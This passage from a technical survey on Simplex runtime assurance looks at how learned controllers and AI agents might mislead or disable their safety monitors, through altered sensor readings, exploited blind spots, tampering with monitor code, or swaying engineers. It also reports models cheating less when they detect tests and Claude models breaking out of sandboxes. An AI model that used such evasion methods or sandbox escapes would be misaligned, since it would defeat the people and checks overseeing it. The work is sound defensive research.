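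Language models are an exception, because they can respond to information about oversight without any change to their weights. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2, using a task the model could complete by cheating. The model cheated in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57 to 53 percent. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. But the result resembles the evolution strategy's behaviour in the simulation-oversight experiment, where the agent could exploit the flaw selectively only because it could tell the simulation from reality.

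Models now often suspect, without being told, that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that in the institute's test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls the property that matters evaluation invariance, meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. Anthropic examined a model's internal states during automated audits and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. Cheema points out that one cannot tell from this figure whether the awareness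 made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

Recognizing tests is different from learning to avoid overrides. A model could learn to recognize tests from text about AI evaluations, without ever being trained with a monitor. Either way, if a controller built on such a model never tries to evade the monitor in testing, an engineer cannot tell whether it has no tendency to do so or has recognized the test. Repeating the test will not separate these explanations unless the engineer can also vary whether the model classifies its situation as a test.

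## Misleading the monitor through sensors and state estimates

A Simplex monitor bases its decisions on a state estimate, so an agent that loses reward when it is overridden gains from any error that makes the machine look safer than it is. The third condition of the Simplex proof excludes such errors by assuming that the estimate is accurate within a stated bound.

### Estimates and residuals

An estimator alternates between prediction and correction. Suppose the last estimate put the example car 60 m from the line at 20 m/s. If the car coasts for 0.1 seconds, the plant model predicts a distance of 58 m. The distance sensor then reads 58.4 m. The residual is the difference between the reading and the prediction, here 0.4 m. Because readings are noisy, the estimator moves its prediction only part of the way towards the reading. If it moves a quarter of the way, the new estimate is 58.1 m.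 Engineers choose the fraction according to how much they trust the sensor relative to the model.

Residuals also serve as an alarm. If a reading differs from the prediction by more than, say, 1 m, the sensor is probably faulty and the estimator can reject the reading. A sudden error of 5 m would set off this alarm at once. But if a failing sensor's error grows by 10 cm per check, the estimate drifts along with it and the residual settles at 40 cm, which is too small to set off the alarm. After five seconds the estimate is nearly 5 m wrong.

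Overestimating the distance to the line by 5 m is enough to cause a crash. At 20 m/s the monitor hands over control when it estimates that the car is 43.2 m from the line, but the car is really 38.2 m away. In the worst case, the complex controller accelerates for one more cycle before the handover, and the car crosses the line at 7 m/s even though the monitor applied the right rule and the safety controller braked as hard as the proof requires. If the estimate were 5 m too short, the car would stop early.

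The monitor's state estimate can go wrong because something alters the sensor readings, because the monitor takes data from the controller it checks, or because working sensors cannot distinguish a safe situation from a dangerous one. Each cause needs a different defence.

### Altered readings

Engineers developed residual tests mainly to catch faulty instruments. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, asked whether the tests also catch deliberate changes. A grid's control centre estimates the state *x* of the network from a list of meter readings *z*. In the simplified model that they studied,

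z = Hx + e,

where the matrix *H* describes the grid and *e* contains the meters' errors. The control centre finds the estimate x̂ that fits the readings best, then computes the size of the remaining mismatch, ‖z − Hx̂‖. If this exceeds a threshold, it concludes that some readings are bad. Engineers set the threshold according to how many false alarms they will accept.

Liu and colleagues proved a limit on all tests of this kind. Suppose the readings change by exactly the amount that a real change *c* in the state would have caused, which is *Hc*. The estimate then shifts by *c*, and

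‖(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)‖ = ‖z − Hx̂‖.

The mismatch is unchanged, so the altered readings pass whenever the original ones would have, however large *c* is. A residual measures how inconsistent the readings are with one another and with the model, so it stays small when they are all consistent with the same wrong state. A stricter threshold does not help, because it rejects the true readings just as often as the altered ones.

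Liu and colleagues point out that such a change is hard to make because it requires both detailed knowledge of the grid and the ability to alter meters. A complex controller may already have that knowledge, so the defence has to rely on preventing it from altering the sensors.

If the agent cannot tamper with some of the sensors, the monitor may still be able to recover the true state. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the condition for this in linear systems without noise. It assumes that up to *q* of the *p* sensors are corrupt and can report any values, but that the set of corrupt sensors stays the same. The estimator can recover the true state from a series of readings if and only if any two different states would produce different readings on more than 2*q* sensors.

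To see where the 2*q* comes from, suppose two states differ on only 2*q* sensors. The readings might come from the first state with half of those sensors corrupt, or from the second state with the other half corrupt. Both explanations involve *q* corrupt sensors and fit the data perfectly, so no estimator can distinguish the two states. The number of corrupt sensors must therefore be less than half the total. Fawzi and colleagues show that almost all linear systems reach this limit, so an estimator can tolerate one corrupt sensor out of three, or two out of five. A longer series of readings can raise the number of corrupt sensors that the estimator tolerates, but only until there are as many time steps as state variables.

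A designer could apply this to the car by fitting three distance sensors, each accurate to 0.5 m. Suppose they read 43.1 m, 43.6 m and 48.4 m. If at most one sensor is corrupt, the monitor can use the middle reading, because it either comes from a sound sensor or lies between the readings of two sound sensors. Its error is at most 0.5 m, so raising the threshold from 43.2 m to 43.7 m restores the guarantee. With only two sensors, the monitor could detect a disagreement but not identify which sensor was wrong.

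The monitor could instead use the shortest reading. This is safe as long as at least one of the three sensors is accurate, but a single corrupt sensor that reads zero can stop the car. A speed-seeking agent also has little to gain from tampering, because lengthening one or two of the readings cannot push the estimate past the accurate sensor's reading, and shortening any of them triggers an override.

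Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, extends this trade-off to runtime assurance in mobile networks, where many of the measurements come from customers' handsets. The main theorem concerns a monitor that never interrupts the complex controller while the state is still within the trigger threshold. Without measurement noise, such a monitor can guarantee safety against *q* corrupt channels if and only if the 2*q* condition holds. (The theorem assumes that the controller can actually reach the states that the readings fail to reveal.)

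The monitor only has to detect whether the network is near an unsafe state, which can be easier than recovering the full state. In a model of six cells in a ring, the full state could be recovered despite one corrupt channel. A monitor that only had to prevent overload in one particular cell could tolerate two corrupt channels, and one that limited the total load could tolerate three.

When too many channels are corrupt, the monitor has to give up either safety or uninterrupted operation. Al-Eryani tested five monitors against the same attack on the model network. A load deviation above 1 counts as overload.

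| Monitor's rule | Highest load deviation | Handover |
|---|---|---|
| Trust one state that fits the readings, which the attacker selects | 52.9 | Never |
| Find the best fit to all the readings | 0.77 | Step 14 |
| Hand over when the readings are ambiguous | 0.23 | Step 5 |
| Hand over when any state that fits the readings is past the threshold | 0.58 | Step 13 |
| The same, but without allowing for the age of the estimate | 18.5 | Step 18 |

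The best-fit monitor did well only because this attack weakened its estimate without misleading it. The fourth rule is the best of the five because it keeps the network safe even when the readings are ambiguous and interrupts only when a possible state is near the limit. The last row shows how easily it can fail. An estimator that compares a series of readings estimates the state at the start of the series, so the monitor has to project that state forward to the present.

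Even under the fourth rule, an attacker can choose when the fallback takes over by driving the state up to the threshold. A speed-seeking agent has no reason to do this, but an agent would have one if its reward were higher under the fallback.

Other researchers have applied the same idea to control systems more generally. *Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) gives conditions under which a linear system stays safe even if more than one state fits the readings. *Secure Safety Filter* (2025) also allows for bounded measurement noise and uses a robust filter to account for all the plausible states.

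### Data from the controller itself

Engineers sometimes let the monitor use the complex controller's data because the monitor's own perception is limited. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applies the Simplex pattern to obstacle detection. A self-driving car's neural networks detect objects, while a simple geometric program searches for obstacles in data from a lidar, which measures distances with laser beams. If the program finds an obstacle that the networks missed and that the car might hit, a safety layer applies the brakes. The program has no information about lanes, so the car may also make an emergency stop for a vehicle parked harmlessly in the next lane.

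*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) reduces these stops by giving the safety layer the lane boundaries detected by the neural network. The safety layer brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. Certification standards normally prohibit a safety layer from using unverified data, so the paper sets out conditions under which doing so does no damage.

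The analysis uses a fault graph. Each node is a function of the driving software, such as lane detection or planning. An arrow from one node to another means that the second depends on the first and may inherit its faults, with some probability. The graph has no loops. Bansal and colleagues classify every function by its relation to the network's obstacle detector, which is the component that the safety layer guards:

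- An upstream function has a path of arrows leading to the obstacle detector.
- A downstream function has a path leading to it from the obstacle detector.
- An independent function has no path to or from the obstacle detector.

Under one theorem, the safety layer can use independent outputs. If lane detection is correct and only the obstacle detector fails, the probability that the fault causes unsafe driving remains zero, as in Perception Simplex. The only added dependency is the safety layer's use of lane detection, which introduces no fault when lane detection is correct.

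Another theorem bars the safety layer from using the outputs of components upstream of the obstacle detector. If one program cleans the sensor data for both the detector and the safety layer, a single fault in that program can make both miss the same obstacle, which Perception Simplex had made impossible. The paper also excludes downstream outputs, because feeding them back to the safety layer would create a loop that the model cannot handle.

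The guarantee does not apply when lane detection and obstacle detection both fail, but the paper compares the risks. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault directly causes unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that the missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the safety layer. The last column uses illustrative values of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Design | Probability of unsafe driving when both fail | Example |
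|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 0.10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.46 |
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.55 |

Bansal and colleagues describe the added risk as marginal, which is true if lane faults seldom mislead the safety layer. In this example they often do, which removes most of the layer's benefit.

The experiments used the driving simulator CARLA, with ten runs for each design and scenario. When the network missed an obstacle in the car's own lane, the unprotected car hit it every time, and both protected designs stopped every time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane, no car hit it, but Perception Simplex completed only one of the ten routes because it stopped unnecessarily, while Synergistic Simplex completed seven.

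Synergistic Simplex also sends data from the safety layer back to the driving software, so that the software can plan a new route around an obstacle it missed. In a separate simulation, the car completed 29 of 39 runs this way instead of stopping. The safety layer checks the new plan and brakes if the plan fails the check, so safety does not depend on trusting the plan. But the exchange gives the driving software information about what the safety layer will permit.

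The claim of independence is weaker than it sounds. In the CARLA experiments, a single neural network, TransFuser++, detected both lane boundaries and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. The two outputs count as independent because neither feeds into the other, but the definition does not cover shared causes. If the graph showed the shared part of the network as its own node, one path would lead from it to the obstacle detector and another through lane detection to the safety layer. A fault in that shared part could disable both protections, which the rule against upstream outputs was meant to prevent.

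The theorem still holds, since it assumes that lane detection is correct. But a shared cause makes that assumption least reliable when the network misses an obstacle. If each output is wrong in one frame in 1,000, and half of the missed obstacles come from a shared fault that also corrupts the lanes, both are wrong in about one frame in 2,000. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in one frame in a million.

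Training can link the two outputs even more closely. Suppose developers train the whole network to finish routes quickly while the safety layer is active. A missed obstacle inside the car's lane leads to an emergency stop. But if the network draws the lane boundary slightly too far in, the same obstacle appears to be in the next lane and the car only releases the throttle. If this saves time and rarely causes a crash, training will tend to shift the boundary inward. Additional training on images with correctly labelled lanes would counteract this shift.

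The CARLA tests could not have shown this effect because the researchers created faults by replaying driving commands recorded on an empty road, and they assumed correct lane detection throughout.

Wan and colleagues avoid the problem with the rule that a monitor can safely use a controller's data if the data can only reduce the set of actions the monitor permits. The safety layer could therefore add obstacles the network detects to its own list, because false ones would only cause extra braking. Skipping a check whenever the controller reports high confidence would be unsafe, because any controller can report it. Synergistic Simplex uses lane data to dismiss obstacles, which enlarges the set of permitted actions and creates both the performance gain and the risk. A separate lane detector, trained only on labelled images, might preserve much of the gain without letting the driving agent influence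 the detector.

The extreme case is a monitor that evaluates agents only by their own messages. Al-Eryani proves that such a monitor cannot tolerate even one corrupt channel, however accurately it detects honest mistakes, because the agents can influence all of its data.

### Situations that sound sensors cannot resolve

Even when nobody has tampered with the sensors, their data can be insufficient to determine whether the car is safe. For example, a lidar's beams spread out with distance. The lidar in one of the Perception Simplex tests has 64 beams across 20 degrees, so at 75 m neighbouring beams are about 40 cm apart on average. A low box at that distance might fit between them.

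Bansal and colleagues worked out from the geometry what their detection program is certain to find. An obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* is sure to be detected if

y ≥ ax + b,

where *a* and *b* depend on the lidar and the program's settings. The program may find smaller obstacles too, but without any guarantee.

With illustrative values of 0.005 for *a* and 10 cm for *b*, the program is certain to detect a box 30 cm high from 40 m away and one 20 cm high from 20 m away. If the program checks every 0.1 seconds, the threshold formula limits the example car to 19.2 m/s when 30 cm boxes might be on the road and 13.4 m/s when 20 cm boxes might be. Bansal and colleagues derive a similar speed limit and test it in simulation. For a car with stronger brakes than the example car and an obstacle 75 cm high, their limit was 17.7 m/s. At starting speeds below that limit, a car whose networks missed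 the obstacle did as well as one that braked from the start.

They also ran the program on Waymo recordings of real traffic in 16 clear-weather scenes. Of 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison confirmed that the program had detected 7,402. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to an obstacle that the program had found but split in two. They concluded that the program had missed none of the obstacles, although this depends on their judgement of those 163.

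The bound applies only if the lidar's beams return from the first solid object they meet, which excludes very absorbent surfaces and deliberate interference with the lidar. Haze cuts the lidar's range to about a tenth, and dense fog to about a hundredth. If the range fell from 100 m to 10 m, the example car would have to slow to 9.2 m/s. The collision guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away.

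An agent can exploit such limits without sending the monitor any false data, because it chooses the route, speed and following distance. For example, a car that follows a lorry closely can measure its distance to the lorry well but cannot detect a stationary object hidden beyond it. If the lorry changes lanes, the car may detect the object too late to avoid it. An agent trained for speed could learn to follow this closely.

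Cryptographically protecting the sensors does not prevent this. Al-Eryani gives the example of a handset that truthfully reports poor reception its owner deliberately caused. The message is authentic and correct, so it passes every security check. If the monitor can still recognize the resulting danger, it responds as usual. The problem arises when the controller can reach a dangerous state that the readings do not reveal. In the six-cell model, a controller could reach these hidden states with three actuators but not with one or two. Limiting what the controller can act on therefore limits which hidden states it can reach.

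Wan and colleagues list the three options that remain when a monitor cannot tell a safe situation from an unsafe one and the risk is unacceptable. Designers can rule out the unsafe situation in advance, for instance by running the car on a fenced track that they keep clear. The monitor can allow only actions that are safe in both situations, such as driving slowly enough to stop for the smallest box, or it can switch to the safety controller.

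### How well the defences work

Separate sensors are the best protection against altered data. In Al-Eryani's network, adding trusted counters inside the base stations raised the number of corrupt channels that the monitor could tolerate. Three counters were enough to determine the state by themselves, so all six handset channels could be corrupt without endangering the network. For the car, one accurate distance sensor that the controller cannot influence would be enough.

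The number of corrupt channels the monitor can tolerate also depends on where the trusted sensors are. With two trusted counters, the monitor could tolerate two corrupt channels if the counters were in adjacent cells, but only one if they were as far apart as possible. Al-Eryani warns that another network might show the opposite. An error of a fraction of a percent in the plant model can also change the calculated tolerance threefold.

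Sensors with separate wiring can still fail together. Three lidars of the same model would miss the same low box and lose range in the same fog. Combining a lidar with a radar or a camera reduces this risk because they tend to fail in different conditions, but the monitor then needs a proven bound for each sensor.

Consistency checks, such as those in the ASTM input manager, need few resources and catch most accidental faults. They also force anyone who alters one reading to alter others to match. But Liu and colleagues' theorem means that passing a check does not prove the estimate is right. An agent that can influence the readings and trains with the check in place also gets feedback on which readings pass.

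In active probing, the monitor makes a small change to the command and checks that the sensors register the expected response. Braking briefly would expose a sensor that was repeating old data. Al-Eryani notes that the monitor must control some means of acting on the plant, which a Simplex monitor could have through its switch. But probing would not reveal the constant 5 m error, because braking changes the true distance and the measured distance by the same amount.

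Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit. If two states give the same readings under every possible command, no amount of probing can distinguish them. If the readings differ slightly, then in a linear system with normally distributed noise the distinguishability δ is at most

δ ≤ (√T / 2) × D,

where *T* is the number of readings and *D* is the largest difference that any probe can produce, measured in units of the noise. Suppose *D* is 0.1. After 100 readings δ is at most 0.5, so a monitor that wrongly permits an unsafe action 1 percent of the time must refuse a useful one at least 49 percent of the time. For the example car, 100 readings take ten seconds, in which it covers 200 m at 20 m/s.

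Margins that grow with uncertainty cover errors from any cause, up to a bound. For the 5 m error, the threshold at 20 m/s would be 48.2 m. If the distance sensor fails and the monitor has to rely on a speed reading accurate to 0.5 m/s, the possible distance error grows by half a metre every second, and the threshold has to grow with it. Bansal and colleagues make a similar allowance in their Waymo test, where the program may overestimate a distance by 10 cm plus 5 percent, or about 2.3 m at 43 m.

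The error bound has to hold for every controller that might drive the car. A bound estimated from one controller's journeys may fail after retraining, because the new controller takes the car into different situations. Wan and colleagues prefer bounds that follow from physical limits on sensor noise, since these do not depend on which controller is driving. They also warn against combining separate estimates carelessly. If a monitor tracks 13 quantities with independent errors, and each has a 95 percent chance of being within its range, there is only a 51 percent chance that all 13 are.

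A wider margin also doesn't help a safety controller that itself relies on the estimate. The example car's safety controller brakes as hard as it can, so a wrong distance makes no difference once it has taken over. But a delivery drone that flies home using a false position will end up in the wrong place, and landing straight down instead is safe only if the monitor has correctly identified what is below.

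## Keeping the complex controller from altering the monitor

Accurate sensors don't help if the complex controller can change or stop the program that reads them. The fourth condition of the Simplex proof is that the assurance components run correctly and on time. An agent may learn to make its monitor slow or lenient if that earns it more reward. The defence against this is isolation, which means that the complex controller cannot alter or delay the assurance components.

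### What the two sides can share

Two programs can be isolated in one respect and exposed in another, so engineers have to check each shared resource separately.

| Shared resource | What the complex controller could do | Effect on the example car at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Overwrite the monitor's code or stored numbers | If the assumed braking changes from 5 to 50 m/s², the threshold falls from 43.2 m to about 6 m |
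| Processor time | Keep the processor, or its connection to memory, busy | A monitor that waits one second for its turn misses ten checks, while the car covers 20 m |
| Communication | Flood the monitor with messages, or send one that crashes it | The monitor works from old readings or stops |
| Power and clock | Cut the chip's power or slow its clock | The monitor and the safety controller fail together |
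| Updates | Install a different version of the monitor | Every later check follows the new version's rule |

Engineers cannot cut off all communication between the complex controller and the monitor, because the monitor has to receive the controller's commands. They can only keep the connection narrow and reject any input that isn't in the expected form.

The cores of a modern processor behave much like separate computers, but they usually share a chip. In *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart*, Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) warn that a fault in a core with the highest privileges may disrupt the power and clock settings of the whole platform, and they conclude that full isolation requires two separate boards. *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026) describes a robot safety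 unit with a separate power domain and an independent watchdog, a hardware timer that triggers a safe state if the software locks up.

### From one computer to separate hardware

Many early Simplex systems ran the complex controller, the monitor and the safety controller as programs on one computer, under one operating system. This protected against logical errors in the complex controller, as the designers intended, but if that controller crashed the operating system, the other two programs would stop as well. Sha's pendulum system, which used three computers, was an exception.

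Bak, Chivukula and colleagues (2009), in *The system-level simplex architecture for improved real-time embedded system safety*, extended the protection to faults in the operating system and the processor. Their design, System-Level Simplex, leaves the complex controller on an ordinary processor and moves the monitor and the safety controller to a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure. The design withstood faults that the researchers injected into the controller software and operating system of an inverted pendulum. They also applied it to a cardiac pacemaker.

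Bak's *Industrial Application of the System-Level Simplex Architecture* (2009) reports an industrial case study that verified the switching logic by model checking, an exhaustive search of a system's possible states, and generated the circuit design from the result. Such a monitor has no operating system for the complex controller to crash. Its safety still depends on the FPGA itself, the FPGA's connections to the sensors and actuators, and the plant model.

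### Timing the main processor

The Stuxnet worm reprogrammed industrial controllers so that motors ran far outside their normal range, while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. In response, *S3A* (Mohan, Bak and colleagues, 2012) introduced the Secure System Simplex Architecture, which adds a timing check to System-Level Simplex. The design assumes that an attacker might gain full administrative privileges on the main computer.

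The check relies on simple control code taking almost the same time on every run. Mohan and colleagues ran their pendulum controller 100,000 times and found that, apart from the first few runs and some rare spikes, it took between 13,070 and 14,660 processor cycles, a range of 0.6 microseconds. The main computer sends the FPGA a message when the control program starts and when it ends. It also sends messages while idle, so that an intruder cannot work unnoticed between runs. If a message comes too early or too late, the FPGA hands control to the safety controller.

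To simulate an attack, the researchers added a loop of harmless arithmetic to the control program. Even the shortest loop pushed the running time out of the band. The FPGA accepted runs of 4.6 to 5.7 microseconds to allow for delays in the connection, so it would detect a missing message within 5.7 microseconds. For comparison, the researchers had the monitor check only the pendulum while they sent the motor the voltage that would topple it fastest. Detection took 100 milliseconds according to the paper's text, although its table gives 10.

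The timing check is an early warning. If an attacker defeats it, a monitor still checks where the pendulum is heading, and the FPGA can still take over. An attacker may be able to defeat the timing check because its messages come from the computer being monitored. Mohan and colleagues note that an attacker could record and replay a naively reported instruction count, and suggest letting the FPGA read the count directly. They also acknowledge that the FPGA would have let Stuxnet's harmful motor speeds through unless someone had programmed it to check for them.

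The timing check can reveal added code, but it also has a weakness against trained agents, because it reveals little about changed behaviour. A neural network with a fixed structure performs the same multiplications whatever its weights are, so a policy that has learned to exploit the monitor would take about as long to run as a harmless one.

Mohan and colleagues state three assumptions:

- Only authorized staff can reach the trusted hardware.
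- The control code is simple and deterministic, with strict timing.
- Engineers rarely update the system, and never remotely.

### Restarting from a clean copy

Restarting a computer from read-only memory removes whatever a fault or an intruder has changed in its working memory. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (Abdi, Mancuso and colleagues, 2017) uses this against accidental faults. A watchdog restarts the whole computer if a safety-critical task misses its deadline. Running all the software on one processor saves money, but the design assumes that a fault can stop the safety controller but not alter its logic. Jagtap and colleagues make the same assumption in a version that allows a neural network as the complex controller. That assumption is reasonable for a crash, but not for an agent that can write to the safety controller's memory.

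Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems*, allow for an attacker who controls all the software on the machine as soon as its outside connections open. Their defence exploits the inertia of physical systems, since even the worst commands need time to do damage:

1. The computer restarts from the read-only copy with its outside connections closed.
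2. The safety controller runs the plant. Meanwhile, another program calculates how long an attacker could issue the worst possible commands before the plant became unrecoverable, allowing for the time the next restart will take.
3. The program sends the result to a separate hardware timer, which accepts only one setting per restart.
4. The connections open and the normal controller takes over.
5. When the time is up, the timer restarts the computer, whatever its software is doing.

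Suppose the example car's computer takes 0.4 seconds to restart, and the motor keeps carrying out the last command during the restart. The car is travelling at 20 m/s, 100 m from the line. After 1.67 seconds of full acceleration, it would have covered 37.5 m and reached 25 m/s, and it would need all of the remaining 62.5 m to stop. The restart takes up 0.4 of those 1.67 seconds, so the normal controller can run for at most 1.27 seconds before it. At the same speed but 60 m from the line, the normal controller can run for only 0.2 seconds. Closer than 53.2 m, it cannot run at all, and the safety controller stays in charge.

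The time lost to restarts depends on how quickly the plant can become unsafe. Abdi and colleagues calculated that a laboratory helicopter had to restart at least every 1.23 seconds, which left its main controller available 64.3 percent of the time. A simulated warehouse heating system could run for up to 6,235 seconds between restarts, so its controller was available 99.9 percent of the time. In tests on the real helicopter, simulated attackers killed the main controller, falsified its sensor data, or switched off the rotors as soon as the connections opened. The helicopter never hit the surface below it, but it made no progress under the rotor attack because restarts and recoveries took up most of the time.

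The design assumes that the timer, the read-only copy, the sensors and the actuators can be trusted, and that the original software contains flaws but nothing malicious. A trained policy makes the assumption about the software less safe, because the policy is part of the copy and every restart restores it unchanged. The guarantee can still hold, since the calculation already allows for the worst commands from the moment the normal controller starts. But the policy must not run while the connections are closed, because the machine then relies on its software being trustworthy. A controller that learns in service also has to save its new weights in a file that survives a restart. If a trusted program reads that file before the timer is set, a corrupted file could undo the protection.

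A restart doesn't repair the flaw that let the attacker in. Abdi and colleagues therefore shuffle the order in which the software creates and runs its tasks, so that an attack that worked once is less likely to work again. This should hinder an attacker who depends on a particular memory layout, but an agent trained through thousands of shuffled restarts would tend to learn whatever works in most of them.

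### Containers and hypervisors

A second computer adds weight, cost and power consumption, all of which are tightly limited on small drones. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2018) instead puts the complex controller in a container on the drone's only computer. A container is a group of programs that the operating system confines to its own files, network and share of resources.

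The attacker in their model enters the container through a software update and tries to starve the rest of the drone of resources. The container has one of the four processor cores to itself, cannot raise its own priority and can send messages only at a limited rate. It receives copies of the sensor data but cannot access the sensors directly. The monitor switches to the safety controller if motor commands stop arriving or the drone tilts too far from its intended attitude.

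In one test, Chen and colleagues ran a program in the container that only read or wrote a large array as fast as possible. The program had its own core and could not access the monitor's data, but the drone still drifted off and crashed because all the cores share one connection to main memory. When the researchers capped each core's rate of memory access, the drone wobbled and then steadied. In another test, a flood of messages from the container sent the drone into widening circles until the monitor cut the connection and switched controllers.

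All this assumes that the attacker cannot leave the container. The container and the monitor share an operating system kernel, so a flaw there could expose both. Chen and colleagues recommend a formally verified operating system but used ordinary Linux, because no available autopilot hardware worked with a verified one.

Nesti and colleagues put the barrier beneath the operating systems, in a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into virtual machines. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, and the monitor and safety controller run in the other. The hypervisor splits the cache between them and reserves memory bandwidth for each, which addresses the weakness that brought down Chen and colleagues' drone. On their pendulum, the network's side has no direct access to the sensors or the motor. On their rover, the two sides exchange data through two buffers, and each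 side can write to only one of them.

The tests provide little evidence of how strong this isolation is. To simulate an attack on the rover, Nesti and colleagues doubled the speed that the network requested. The monitor limited the speed near walls, and the rover finished its course. This tested the switching rule, but the simulated attack did not include any attempt to break out of one virtual machine or slow down the other. The design relies on the hypervisor and the chip, including the shared power and clock that worried Jagtap and colleagues.

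### Which assumptions hold for a learned controller

The weakest assumption is deterministic timing, because neural networks run with unpredictable delays. Nesti and colleagues' pendulum network has only 769 parameters, yet the full exchange between the two virtual machines took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds. A timing check that accepted this range would leave a gap of 3.7 milliseconds, or about ten million cycles on the 2012 processor, compared with about 3,000 cycles in the original check. The comparison is rough, because the newer figure includes communication, and a network on dedicated hardware could have far more regular timing. A language model is harder to time because the length of its output varies.

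An alternative is to check which operations the processor carries out. *WarpGuard* (2026) does this for AI programs that run partly on graphics processors, with a robot's safety monitor as its motivating example. It assumes the operating system, graphics drivers and hardware are trustworthy, so it does not protect against an agent with administrative privileges, which the 2012 design was meant to withstand. Changed weights could probably also pass this check, because they alter the numbers but not the sequence of operations.

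The ban on remote updates is also hard to keep. Developers retrain learned controllers often, and Wan and colleagues say new versions come too quickly to recertify the whole control loop each time. Simplex normally makes this recertification unnecessary, but the timing check removes that advantage because its accepted range is specific to one version of the complex controller. Every upgrade then requires a change to the trusted hardware. For a controller that changes every few weeks, plain System-Level Simplex is safer, even though it detects intruders later.

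The assumption about access is the easiest to satisfy, at least for a small machine. The monitor can sit on its own chip with no network connection. Mohan, Bak and colleagues (2013) add, in the published version of *S3A*, that engineers could disable the chip's programmability to prevent tampering. But then nobody could correct mistakes in the monitor. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (2026) reports that testing found defects in the harness's safety layer, including a height check that could have hidden a breach of the drone's permitted area. The developers fixed them in August 2026. If the safety layer could not have been updated, they would have had to replace the hardware.

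### Designs that treat the AI as the attacker

Recent experience with general-purpose models shows why engineers should not assume that an intended boundary is actually there. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which misconfigured tests let Claude models reach and break into real outside systems. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reports that, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5.

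These models had far more general abilities than a network that balances a pendulum, but a drone whose planner is a language model could face the same problem. A container or a hypervisor protects the monitor only if it is configured correctly. If no wire connects the planner to the monitor's programming port, a configuration error cannot give the planner access through that port.

In *Governable AI*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) assume that the AI aims to cause a catastrophe and has the complete source code of every component. The AI runs on a device physically separate from the machine it controls. In their car example, a separate control unit connects to the sensors and actuators, and the AI can only send it commands. The unit checks each command against a set of rules and replaces those that fail. At start-up, a security chip verifies that the unit's software carries a valid digital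 signature. Engineers sign new software and rules on two offline terminals, which are switched off when not in use.

Wang and colleagues argue that even unlimited intelligence could not forge such a signature. Guessing a 256-bit key is infeasible for any adversary, provided that standard cryptographic assumptions hold and the key does not leak. This is a strong argument about forgery, but an attacker may not need to forge a signature. If the program that reads the AI's commands has a memory error, a carefully constructed command might take over the unit while all its signatures remain valid. The design therefore still needs a monitor simple enough to verify, as Simplex did from the start. Wang and colleagues exclude attacks on the hardware itself but consider software attacks that target hardware.

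A signature proves only who approved a rule. An engineer might ask the agent why the monitor keeps interrupting it, accept its explanation and sign a looser threshold. The update would be authentic, but the agent would have influenced the monitor without modifying it directly. To prevent this, the people who approve changes need evidence that does not come from the agent, such as a new proof or tests on separate equipment.

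*Hardware-Enforced Semantic Coordination for Safety-Critical Real-Time Autonomous Systems* (Borghoff, Bottoni and Pareschi, 2026) also proposes moving enforcement into hardware, by placing an FPGA between AI agents and the machines they direct. The FPGA would discard outdated messages and block sensitive actions until a person had authorized them. The paper presents a concept without a prototype or measurements, and it does not resolve how to change the rules during a mission without losing the hardware's guarantees. According to *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control*, guidance proposed by EASA, the European aviation regulator, for the highest level of automation describes an oversight system that is independent of the AI in both function and technology. A virtual machine on the same chip as the AI might meet the requirement for functional independence, but it would have difficulty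 meeting the one for technological independence.

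## Who has the last word over the system

Even a tamper-proof monitor cannot protect the system if the safety controller's commands do not reach the machine. The fifth condition of the Simplex proof is therefore authority: the safety controller's command must prevail on every route by which anything can affect the system.

Authority and isolation can fail separately. If a car's complex controller has a second connection to the motor, running the monitor on its own locked chip makes the car no safer, because the controller can still bypass the switch. If that connection is removed, every command has to pass through the switch, but a complex controller that can write to the monitor's memory can still control what the switch does.

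### A switch on every route

SOTER, a robot programming framework by Desai and colleagues, enforces part of this requirement in its compiler. The complex controller and the safety controller must publish on exactly the same output channels, so the safety controller can command everything the complex controller can. Two separately guarded modules may not share an output. These rules cover only the channels that the program declares, so the compiler cannot detect an extra wire or an open network port.

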